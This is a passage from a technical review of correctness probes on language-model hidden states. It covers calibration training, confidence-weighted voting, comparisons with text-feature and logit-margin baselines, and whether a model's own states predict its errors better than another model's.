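| Model | Questions | Error before | Error after | Error after, averaged labels | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, averaged labels |
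| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.825 | 0.928 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-14B | Other three | 0.542 | 0.113 | 0.099 | 0.715 | 0.783 | 0.785 |
| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.247 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.669 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Other three | 0.634 | 0.140 | 0.089 | 0.636 | 0.783 | 0.789 |

The original models were badly overconfident, especially on the harder sets. When the researchers asked Qwen about several mutually exclusive answers to one question, its confidences added up to 229% on average, and training reduced this to 138%. The new labels account for most of the improvement. A Qwen model trained on the same kind of texts with the original numbers still had an error of 0.159 on TriviaQA and 0.522 on the other three sets.

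A simpler label is the share of a question's samples that were right, which needs no probe. This share estimates the model's true accuracy on a question more closely than the average probe score does, but it worked less well as a training label, with errors of 0.093 and 0.227 for Qwen. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's score because that score depends on the model's hidden states, whereas the model can only memorise the part of its accuracy that those states don't reflect. Their tests fit this explanation but don't prove it.

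Averaging the labels discards all differences between answers to the same question, so this version of the probe is not trained to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Its confidence is still the best calibrated, and is as good or better in almost every comparison. This is further evidence that the probe's useful information is mostly about the question.

### Votes weighted by score

In a weighted vote with many samples, an answer's total is proportional to its frequency times its average score. "Dean Koontz" has 42 votes and "Stephen King" has 47, so "Dean Koontz" would win if its average score were at least 12% higher. In the two-answer case in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, giving correct answers twice the weight of incorrect ones lowers the share of samples they need to win from a half to a third.

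Weighting can also exceed the ceiling derived above. Take the same probe, with p = 0.3, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, and suppose all the wrong answers are identical. Correct flagged answers make up 24% of the samples and wrong flagged answers 14%. A single flagged answer is correct 63% of the time however large N is, but a vote among the flagged answers is correct about 82% of the time with 32 samples and 97% with 128. Plain majority vote would almost always be wrong. The weighted vote fails if wrong flagged answers outnumber correct ones, as they would with p = 0.1, when wrong flagged answers would make up 18% of the samples and correct ones 8%.

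The measured gains are smaller. The Qwen model that had learned to state the probe's confidence answered TriviaQA questions 16 times each, and the researchers used its stated confidence as the weight:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| One sample | 74.7 |
| Highest stated confidence | 77.8 |
| Majority vote | 78.6 |
| Weighted vote | 79.1 |
| Oracle | 87.2 |

The weighted vote beats the single most confident answer by 1.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3). Its lead over majority vote is 0.5 points (95% interval −0.1 to 1.0). All three selectors gain little beyond eight samples. In CLUE, voting was also more reliable than picking the top-ranked trace.

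Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, weight votes by a probe's estimates. They train an encoder to compress each reasoning step into a small set of active features, and a classifier on those features to predict whether the step is correct. The classifier is right about 79% of the time on GSM8K with the Qwen2.5-0.5B version, compared with 70% for a naive baseline. Weighting votes by its predictions consistently beat majority vote across several reasoning benchmarks. Since the encoder has its own training run, this isn't quite the same as a probe on a frozen generator. STEP's weighted vote, which also beat majority vote, used the generator's own hidden states.

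Stated confidence can serve as a vote weight without any training. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), the small commercial model gpt-4.1-nano answered eight classification tasks with 16 samples per prompt. Weighting votes by a stated confidence from 0 to 10 worked best, and weighting them by three verbal levels also beat majority vote. The majority vote used samples from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the different prompt may account for some of the difference.

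*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a reasoning trace short, has the model finish it again several times, and weights each answer's vote by how often that answer recurs. With two candidate answers, this can select a correct minority answer if correct answers recur more often than wrong ones. The method doesn't need hidden states, but every vote requires extra generation.

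In the broadest test, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares seven confidence-weighted methods with majority vote across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than majority vote after a correction for the number of tests. Such a correction makes small gains hard to establish, but weighting also almost never changed the chosen answer, and when it did, the new answer was right 56.3% of the time.

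Weights that mostly track question difficulty would behave this way. If every answer to an easy question gets a weight of about 0.9 and every answer to a hard one gets about 0.3, the weights multiply all the vote totals for a question by nearly the same number, and the most common answer still wins. Like picking the top-scoring answer, weighted voting needs scores that differ between answers to the same question, but it can use smaller differences because it averages them over many samples.

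## How much the visible text and the output probabilities already reveal

Like a probe, the visible text and the generator's output probabilities can distinguish between answers to the same question. The text shows, for example, whether an answer stops before its conclusion. The output probabilities can rank answers even when the generator gives the same yes-or-no verdict on all of them. A probe that picks well has found something hidden only if it beats these simpler signals, and three studies from 2026 show how much the result depends on which of them a test includes.

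### Picking the answer that looks finished

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin studied a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model, which runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. In each question, the model reads some facts and rules and has to label a statement as true, false or impossible to determine from them. Kirin sampled four answers per question and trained a linear probe on the hidden states of complete answers. For 39 test questions, the sampled answers included both right and wrong ones. The probe picked a right answer for 34 of these questions, while random picking would be expected to do so for 23.0.

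A second selector used no hidden states, only an answer's length, whether it had a final-answer line, whether it had hit the token limit, and a ratio of lengths. It picked a right answer 35 times. In 34 of the 39 groups, at least one answer had no readable conclusion and so counted as wrong. In 26 of those groups, avoiding such answers guaranteed a right pick.

Kirin then removed this shortcut by resampling until every question had four answers with a readable conclusion. On the 32 test questions with mixed answers, the probe picked correctly 27 times and the text features 24 times, while random picks would average 20.7 correct. The probe still beats chance, but the 95% interval for its nine-point lead over the text features runs from −6 to +25 points. If the true lead is nine points, getting an interval that excludes zero would take about 95 mixed questions. Because only 32 of the 110 test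 questions were mixed, that would require more than 300 test questions.

Text can also reveal an answer's quality before any conclusion appears. In another test on 1,164 harder logic questions, the probe read only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from answers that had not yet stated a result. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 test pairs. That is far better than Bulut's probes did early in MATH solutions. But a classifier that only counts words and short strings of letters in the same text reached 75%, and DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on that text, reached 72%.

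Much of this signal seems to come from wrong answers reaching their conclusions early. In 78% of all 237 mixed pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe was right 76% of the time on those pairs and 52% on the rest. Once both answers were finished, picking the one that concluded later would therefore have done slightly better than the probe. On an earlier set of questions, the probe ranked answers about ten points better than DeBERTa, but Kirin treats that comparison as descriptive. The held-out pairs alone showed no measurable difference.

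### A model that answers YES 1,200 times

Villuri and colleagues designed a test in which the length and format of the model's answer reveal nothing. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to reply only YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Each of the 600 problems appeared twice, once with a valid conclusion and once with a conclusion made invalid by a single edit. The two versions share their premises, so a signal that tracks only the difficulty of the premises can't separate them. The problems follow 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure missing from its training data.

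The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Its logit margin between YES and NO still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any training. A linear probe on its hidden states reached 0.964, a smaller gain over the model's output probabilities than the 50% accuracy would suggest.

Greedy decoding answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. For this model the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and not one of the 1,200 margins was negative. Valid conclusions tended to get larger margins than invalid ones, but the greedy answer discards that difference. Four made-up margins show the effect:

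| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 2.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 3.8 | YES | YES |
| B | Yes | 3.1 | YES | YES |
| C | No | 3.3 | YES | YES |
| D | No | 2.2 | YES | NO |

Moving the threshold raises accuracy from 50% to 75%. The AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order of the four margins hasn't changed. In the experiment, Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. The fitted threshold was about 2.93 every time and raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, and this requires no labelled examples, only knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

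Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to 81.4%. The AUROC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The P(True) prompt behind the 40% gap in *Inside-Out* had no worked examples. If examples mostly move the threshold, as they did here, adding them would do little to close that gap, which is a gap in ranking.

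Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so the offset does no harm there. A model that calls every one of its answers correct can still choose among them by its margin. The comparison that matters for selection is 0.964 against 0.887, and the difference shrinks in larger models:

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the written answer (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
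| Accuracy with a fitted threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| Margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Gap before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's written answers are worse than the 4-billion-parameter model's because in 113 of the 1,200 cases its answer contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids this separate problem too.

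### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

From these measurements, Villuri and colleagues derive a way to classify cases where a model's answers carry no information:

| Regime | Margin | Probe | What could recover the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscalibration | Ranks well | Ranks well | Moving the threshold |
| Concealment | Near chance | Ranks well | Reading the hidden states |
| Absence | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing tested here |

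Qwen3-0.6B's logic verdicts show mostly miscalibration, with some concealment. For a case of absence, the researchers used a maze task in which an ant moves around a grid and the candidate conclusion states its final position. Each wrong position was the true end point of another path, so the candidate alone doesn't show whether it is correct, and a probe that read only the candidate scored 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, its margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little information to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

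The gap of 0.118 on the maze task is larger than the gap on the logic problems, and the maze text has the fewest clues. So for small models, the maze is better evidence of concealed information than the headline result, although the probe ranks answers much less accurately there in absolute terms.

The wording of the logic problems contains clues to the answer. When Villuri and colleagues ran the model on the conclusions without the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the matching probe with the premises. An invalid conclusion often sounds implausible by itself, especially if the edit that made it invalid was a negation, where the probe without premises reached 0.933. When the edit only swapped the roles of two things and kept the same words, that probe fell to 0.592, while the one with premises reached 0.915. The hidden states therefore contain information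 about validity that depends on the premises, but the overall AUROC also reflects how plausible the conclusions sound.

The margin also has a weakness, because it depends on how the question is asked. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, while the ranking changed much less. The ranking broke down when the answer words were arbitrary symbols. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" otherwise, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one option order, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed and changing the threshold could not fix it.

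An output score can also fail because the software reads the probability at the wrong position. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found that the default P(True) score in lm-polygraph, a library of uncertainty measures, looks up the probability of "True" where the model is about to write something else. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Qwen3-14B's most likely next token at that position was always an option letter. The default score ranked the Qwen3 models' right answers no better than chance on MMLU and worse than chance on TriviaQA. Comparing the probabilities of A and B after the words "The possible answer is (" raised the AUROC on MMLU by 0.129, and on TriviaQA it beat all fourteen of the library's scores in the single-answer comparison. A probe compared only with the default score would seem to reveal knowledge that the output probabilities already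 express.

### Labels that reward length

Villuri and colleagues also ran the more usual kind of experiment, in which the models wrote the conclusions themselves, because choosing among sampled answers means judging the model's own text. A probe on the models' hidden states seemed to predict which conclusions were correct. The researchers compared the probe with a classifier that used ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

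At first, an answer counted as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference. With these labels, the text features reached an AUROC of 0.870 on unfamiliar structures and the probe reached 0.856. Two strong language models then relabelled the answers independently and agreed on at least 99% of them. With the new labels, the text features reached 0.947 for the 4B model and the probe only 0.818. A more lenient definition of "correct" gave 0.970 and 0.837. Adding the hidden states to the text features did not improve the prediction. Most wrong answers were fragments or half of a conclusion, so an incomplete answer was usually wrong.

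A long answer has more chances to include the right keywords, so the keyword rule tends to label long answers correct. Hidden states reflect length and wording, so a probe can learn to predict the rule's labels without detecting correctness. Testing on new logical structures doesn't expose the problem, because the rule has the same bias there. The better labels cut the share of answers marked correct from 15.7% to 5.5%, so at least about two thirds of the answers the rule had accepted were wrong.

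Kirin found similar faults in an earlier test on GSM8K. The original protocol stopped the model after 224 tokens, and 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that reached a readable result were correct, so the original labels partly reflected whether the model finished in time. The protocol also cut each text just before the correct number first appeared, to hide it from the probe. As a result, where the text ended depended on the label the probe was supposed to predict.

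Text baselines are just as sensitive to how answers are labeled. The looped model often keeps writing after it has answered, and in the first set of logic questions Kirin graded the last answer. Grading the first answer instead changed 77 of 1,745 labels. DeBERTa's pooled AUROC on the first 48 tokens then fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose from 0.758 to 0.777. Only 29 wrong answers remain in the test, too few to establish under either labeling whether DeBERTa or the probe is better.

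These results apply most directly to small models whose failures are visible in the text. Answers of a few words contain much less information that text features can capture. In *Inside-Out*, for example, classifiers given only the text performed at chance.

### Scoring the option's text or its letter

Hidden states outperform output probabilities by much more in the third study, which used multiple-choice questions. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran a model on each of 50 questions once for each option, with that option as the answer. They applied the difference-of-averages method from the first section, but took the difference between right and wrong options within each question before averaging over the 50. An option's score is the dot product of its hidden state, scaled to length one, and the resulting direction. The best layer was 56% to 70%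 of the way through the network.

When the researchers subtracted the hidden state for an empty answer instead of those for the wrong options, the resulting direction mostly captured whether an answer was present. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this version was right 27.6% of the time for Gemma-2-2B, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The version that subtracted wrong answers reached 66.5%. A logistic regression trained on the same examples came within 2.1 points of the simple average for every model, so more elaborate fitting helped little.

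As a baseline, Armstrong and colleagues chose the option whose text had the highest average log-probability after the question. The direction beat this baseline on ARC-Challenge for all five models, by 9.7 to 32.0 points. The largest gain was for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the gains were 38 to 52 points. The researchers concluded that the models represent correctness internally but fail to use this information in their outputs.

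That conclusion depends on how one reads the outputs. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways to score a multiple-choice question. Cloze scoring, which Armstrong and colleagues used, appends each option to the question separately and measures the probability of its text. Lettered scoring lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and takes the letter with the highest probability. Cloze scoring can reject a correct option because of its wording. If the model would normally write "CO2", it may give "carbon dioxide" a low probability. Lettered scoring avoids this problem and lets the model compare the options directly.

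*Correctness Is a Direction* measures all its gains against cloze scoring. The gains show that hidden states can identify correct options better than the probability of each option's text does, but not that hidden states contain information that would be missing from the models' output if they were prompted to answer with an option's letter.

Cloze scoring does especially badly on TruthfulQA, getting only 29% to 40% of the questions right. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to cloze scoring giving higher scores to confident answers, which are often wrong there. The direction may have detected truth, or only typical wording, such as the cautious phrasing of many true answers. Computing a direction from the answers alone, without the questions, would show how much of the gain depends on matching an answer to its question.

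The lettered score has an advantage over the direction because the model sees all the options together. One could do the same with sampled answers by listing the distinct ones and asking the generator for a letter. This is a natural alternative to a probe, but the selection tests by Orgad and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues did not include it. The order of the options can affect the result, so *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* also scores each question with its options reversed.

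Armstrong and colleagues also ran one test on free text. A model gave five answers to each TriviaQA question, one by greedy decoding and four by sampling, and the direction from ARC-Challenge picked among them. It chose correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the greedy answer alone and 46.7% for the oracle. The percentages fit a test of as few as 150 questions, in which case the 0.7-point loss is a single answer. The direction didn't help, but this isn't a fair test of probes in general, because the direction was trained on short options while the sampled answers were often sentences. It also came from a different task, and directions for different tasks tend to be nearly orthogonal. A probe trained on the model's own TriviaQA samples, like that of Orgad and colleagues, avoids both problems.

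### What remains after a fair comparison

Better baselines shrink the probe's advantage but don't always remove it. In the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, the 95% interval for the probe's advantage with the 8B model runs from 0.0001 to 0.0189, which just excludes zero. With the 4B model, the probe was right on 52 (63%) of the 82 problems the model got wrong, but wrong on about 30 that the model got right, for a net gain of 1.8 points.

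For selection, such gains are small. If the AUROCs also held between sampled answers, then by the formula for two samples in the previous section, a gap of 0.008 would add at most 0.4 points of accuracy, and the 0.6B model's gap of 0.076 at most 3.8. The margin also requires no labels, whereas each probe here was trained on 1,160 labelled examples. But the margin requires an extra prompt for every sampled answer, while a probe can use states the generator has already computed.

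The logic and maze problems are synthetic, and no model in that study has more than 8 billion parameters. A probe might add more on natural questions, but the evidence is mixed. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first predicts errors from output-side information, then adds hidden states. Adding hidden states raises the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, where an answer is correct if an identifier exists in a database, the gains are only 0.002 and 0.004, because the baseline is already close to perfect. All four intervals exclude zero, but only the Llama gain on multiple choice is clearly above 0.02.

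*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds a smaller benefit from hidden states. Its hidden-state probe is up to three points more accurate than the best predictor based on the prompt, which is within the variation between test splits, and it is 2.5 points less accurate for obscure subjects. The paper suggests that correctness may be harder to read from hidden states than refusal because refusal is the model's own decision, so its hidden states must encode it, while correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model need not represent.

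A claim that a probe reads hidden correctness therefore needs several comparisons, depending on what else the probe might have learned:

| Possible explanation | Comparison |
| --- | --- |
| Unfinished or malformed answers | A selector based on length, format and completeness, and a test with finished answers only |
| Wording of the answer | A text classifier trained on the same labels, and a probe on the answer without its question |
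| The model's own verdict | The YES-NO margin or a lettered choice, with several prompts and checked token positions |
| Agreement between samples | Answer frequency |
| Question difficulty | Within-question AUROC |
| A faulty labelling rule | A check by people or a strong judge, and a rerun with the corrected labels |

Ideally, the baseline combines these signals, and the test measures how much the hidden states add. Kirin built such a baseline for the four-sample logic questions from each finished answer's length, token probabilities and agreement with the other answers, along with features of the question. Adding the 48-token probe to this baseline gave no measurable improvement in deciding which answers to trust.

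Kirin's earlier versions combined the signals by compressing 24,576 hidden-state values and a handful of text features together, keeping only the directions with the most variance. In one set, the text features received 0.011% of the weight, so the "combined" predictor was effectively the probe alone. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the other features afterwards fixes this. On 599 new questions, with the probe's input covering the text up to the final-answer line, the hidden states appeared to add 0.095 to the AUROC. With the corrected method and two measures of question difficulty in the baseline, they added 0.032, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.098.

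## Whether a model's own states say more than another model's

A probe on the generator's hidden states can be compared with text features, output probabilities, or a probe on a different model. In the last case, the second model reads the same text, and the probe uses that model's hidden states to predict whether the generator is right. If this outside probe does as well as a self-probe, which uses the generator's own states, then those states hold no private information about the generator's errors. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a similar condition for privileged access: the hidden states must reveal something that can't be recovered from the input. In one test they re-examined, models predicted labels computed from their own hidden states, and classifiers given only the input did equally well.

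### No advantage over all questions

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each of the two models would answer MMLU questions correctly. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When the predictors also saw the models' answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers, and conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness.

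Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on another model's, keeping the models frozen. The generators were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three datasets tested factual recall (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA, without supporting documents) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K, a newer set of grade-school problems). Each model gave one greedy answer per question. A logistic regression then used the hidden state at the last token of the question to predict whether that answer was correct. For an outside probe, the hidden state came from one of the other models, but the labels still recorded whether the generator's answer was correct.

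Over all questions, the self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's did slightly better than the outside probes on factual questions, but Gemma's states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models. This suggests that Gemma's advantage comes from representing the questions well. In mathematics, no self-probe was reliably better than the outside probes.

### What agreement between models hides

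Ashuach and colleagues argue that this test can't detect private knowledge, because models mostly get the same questions right and wrong. Any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

Suppose two models agree in this sense on 80 of 100 questions. A probe that perfectly predicted the outside model's results, with no other information about the generator, would still be right about the generator on those 80 questions and wrong on the other 20. The consensus masks the difference between predicting one model's results and predicting the other's, hence the paper's title.

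The remedy is to train the probes on all questions but test them only on those where one model is right and the other is wrong. This leaves between 1,588 and 2,320 of the 10,000 TriviaQA questions, depending on the pair of models. Training only on these questions would undermine the comparison. The generator is right on them exactly when the outside model is wrong, so a probe could predict the outside model's result and reverse it.

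On the disagreements, the self-probe had a significant lead in all nine combinations of generator and factual dataset. A follow-up added Qwen3-32B, both as a generator and as a stronger outside source. For this follow-up, the table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus the best outside probe's, using the best layer. The first number in each cell is for all questions and the second is for disagreements.

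| Dataset | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | +0.031 / +0.081 | −0.007 / +0.030 | −0.005 / +0.039 | +0.001 / +0.012 |
| Mintaka | +0.011 / +0.056 | −0.011 / +0.065 | +0.009 / +0.033 | −0.005 / +0.005 |
| HotpotQA | +0.024 / +0.035 | −0.012 / +0.042 | +0.000 / +0.031 | −0.003 / +0.045 |
| MATH | −0.004 / +0.005 | −0.010 / −0.007 | +0.004 / +0.011 | −0.016 / +0.001 |
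| GSM1K | −0.028 / −0.145 | −0.009 / −0.090 | −0.029 / −0.096 | −0.018 / +0.015 |

On factual questions where the models disagree, the probe on a model's own states beats the outside probe in all twelve comparisons, nine of them significantly. There is essentially no difference on MATH. On GSM1K the outside probe is usually better, though those figures are noisy because any two of the three original models disagree on only 142 to 216 questions.

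The factual advantage is small, and the self-probes still predict weakly on the disagreements. The paper also gives each lead as a share of the distance from the outside probe to a perfect score, so the AUROCs can be calculated. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe scores about 0.78 on all questions and 0.56 on the disagreements, where the outside probe scores about 0.48. For the three smaller generators, the factual self-probes all score between roughly 0.53 and 0.59 on the disagreements. Most of what a question-only probe can predict is therefore shared between models, which fits the earlier evidence that such probes mainly detect difficulty.

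I also think the test exaggerates the advantage somewhat. The imaginary probe above scored zero on the disagreements because it knew about the wrong model, and a real outside probe has a milder form of the same problem. In training, it learns to rely on signs that the outside model will succeed, because the generator usually succeeds too, but on the disagreements those signs predict the wrong outcome. Ashuach and colleagues argue that the disagreements aren't just harder to predict, because that would hurt both kinds of probe equally, and outside probes lose more. The misleading signs would also make outside probes lose more. This problem can arise only if the outside model's states contain information specific to that model, so the evidence for private knowledge still holds, but the size of the lead is a poor measure of how much a generator's own states add.

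### Why recall and mathematics might differ

Whether a model can recall a fact depends on what it happened to learn. Two models can represent a question about an obscure novelist equally well, yet only one may have stored the title of the novelist's book. On factual questions, the self-probe has no lead in the early layers, but one appears about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grows from there. This pattern fits the explanation that the lead comes from retrieving the fact. In mathematics, no layer shows a consistent lead.

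The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on the problem itself, which any competent model can represent. On MATH, both kinds of probe reach an AUROC of about 0.7 on the disagreements for Gemma and Qwen2.5, by the same calculation as above. Which of two models will solve a problem is then partly predictable from the problem, without private information from either. (For Llama, neither kind of probe beats chance.)

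Another test suggests that familiar names and topics matter to probe accuracy. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, ran these through the generator, and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. On TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH, these probes kept about three quarters of the original probes' advantage over guessing. On GSM1K they fell to chance, since knowing that a problem mentions a savings account gives little information about the calculation.

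Mathematics might show no private signal for a simpler reason. The probe is applied to the question, before the model has written any steps, and many mathematical errors happen later, in the arithmetic or reasoning. A short factual answer depends much more on what the model has already retrieved by the end of the question. The experiment therefore can't rule out that a model has private information about a finished mathematical solution.

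### When the outside model reads the answer too

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared probes that also read the answer, which selection requires. They focused on errors that a model repeats in its greedy answer and in all 15 samples. These errors are largely specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one.

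For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a self-probe separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.825. The table shows what happened when another model read the same questions and answers:

| Outside model | Outside probe alone | Combined with self-probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
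| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

A probe on a model less than half the generator's size nearly matches the self-probe, and a probe on a model ten times the generator's size beats it. Combining the self-probe with the outside probe helps when the outside model is small, but with Qwen2.5-72B the best weight for the self-probe was zero. A large model probably does better because it can answer more of the questions correctly. The generator's states may therefore still hold private information, but a stronger model can more than make up for not having it.

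No selector can avoid an error that appears in every sample, but the same advantage could matter when 29 of 30 samples agree on a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues scored one answer per question, so they didn't test this directly.

Detecting errors with another model's hidden states is easier when the prompt contains the evidence. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) gave four models a source text, a question and a finished response, and trained probes on their hidden states to detect claims the source doesn't support. AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter reader to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Each probe covered responses from six generators, including GPT-4, whose hidden states are not available. Leaving a generator out of training lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. Some of the pooled score comes from differences in how often the generators produce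 unsupported claims. When AUROC is computed separately for each generator, the average is 0.857 for the largest reader. The paper doesn't compare these probes with probes on the generators' own hidden states, but a reader that has the source can check claims without access to the generator's stored knowledge.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, compared probes on a model's own states with probes on another model's, on the harder task of finding the token where a hallucination starts. Probes on the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 beat probes on Mistral-7B's own states with three of five classifier designs. The best scores were 0.242 for SmolLM2 and 0.221 for Mistral-7B, on a precision-recall measure where guessing gives 0.005. The test set had only 57 such tokens and the experiment used one random seed, so this is weak evidence that a smaller outside model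 can do better. Still, the results show no sign that using a model's own states gives a large advantage.

### Does a probe beat confidence when the model is sure?

A model's states could also be useful because they reveal errors that its own confidence misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Each model read a claim and the question of whether it was true, and its confidence was the probability of "Yes". The researchers kept the half of the claims on which this probability was furthest from 0.5, and compared its AUROC with that of a probe on the final layer. The table gives the median gain from using the probe, for two ways of fitting it:

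| Dataset | Confident verdicts that are wrong | Gain, difference of averages | Gain, logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Geometry of Truth (simple statements) | 12% | +0.03 | +0.13 |

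On TruthfulQA, both probes beat confidence for every model. On RTE the gain is small with either probe, and on IMDB and BoolQ the difference of averages gains almost nothing. Gorbett and colleagues explain that models are usually right when confident on these datasets, which leaves little for a probe to add.

The gain varies widely between models, which the medians don't show. It is never above 0.06 for Llama-405B, even on TruthfulQA, but ranges from 0.14 to 0.54 for GPT-J-6B, an old model without instruction training. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from how badly some models' one-word answers express what those models represent internally. The experiment used no chat template and turned reasoning off, which may have made some models' confidence less reliable than in normal use. The claims also came from fixed datasets, not from the models' own samples.

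Reading hidden states did not make different models' errors more independent. Two models both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With the difference-of-averages probes, both models accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for their outputs after matching how often each said "true". But ρ was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the outputs, so the improvement came from accuracy.

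The formula also helps in choosing an outside model. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, this lowers the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving one model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers that share to 6.3%. A more accurate outside model is therefore a better choice here than an equally accurate one from another family, although Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a different family can also help.

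### Which model to read when choosing an answer

The strongest argument for using the generator's own states is that they require almost no extra computation, whereas an outside model has to process every sampled answer again. With a 3-billion-parameter reader and a 14-billion-parameter generator, this adds about a fifth to the computation needed to generate the answers. If the two models are the same size, the computation roughly doubles. When the generator is open and no stronger model is available, a self-probe is the sensible default, even if the generator's states contain no information that another model's states lack.

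Private information is another reason to use a self-probe for factual recall without documents, but the evidence so far is about whether to trust the model on a question. Ashuach and colleagues' probes read only the question, so they could help decide when to abstain or look something up, but not how to choose between sampled answers such as "Blaenavon" and "Caerleon".

When the source text is in the prompt, any capable model's hidden states will probably work. The same may be true for mathematics, though that evidence comes from probes that were never given a solution. If the generator is behind an API, another model's states are the only option. If one can run a much stronger model, Tan and colleagues' results suggest probing that model instead, but one should also compare the probe with having that model answer the question directly.

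A direct test for selection would compare the within-question AUROCs of a self-probe and an outside probe on the same sampled answers, using some outside models as strong as the generator and some stronger. None of these experiments does this. It would also help to include questions that the generator gets wrong with high confidence, because a self-probe may partly reproduce the generator's judgement of its own answer, as Lu (2026) found in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*. An outside model need not share that judgement.

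## Whether the probe follows truth or the model's own judgement

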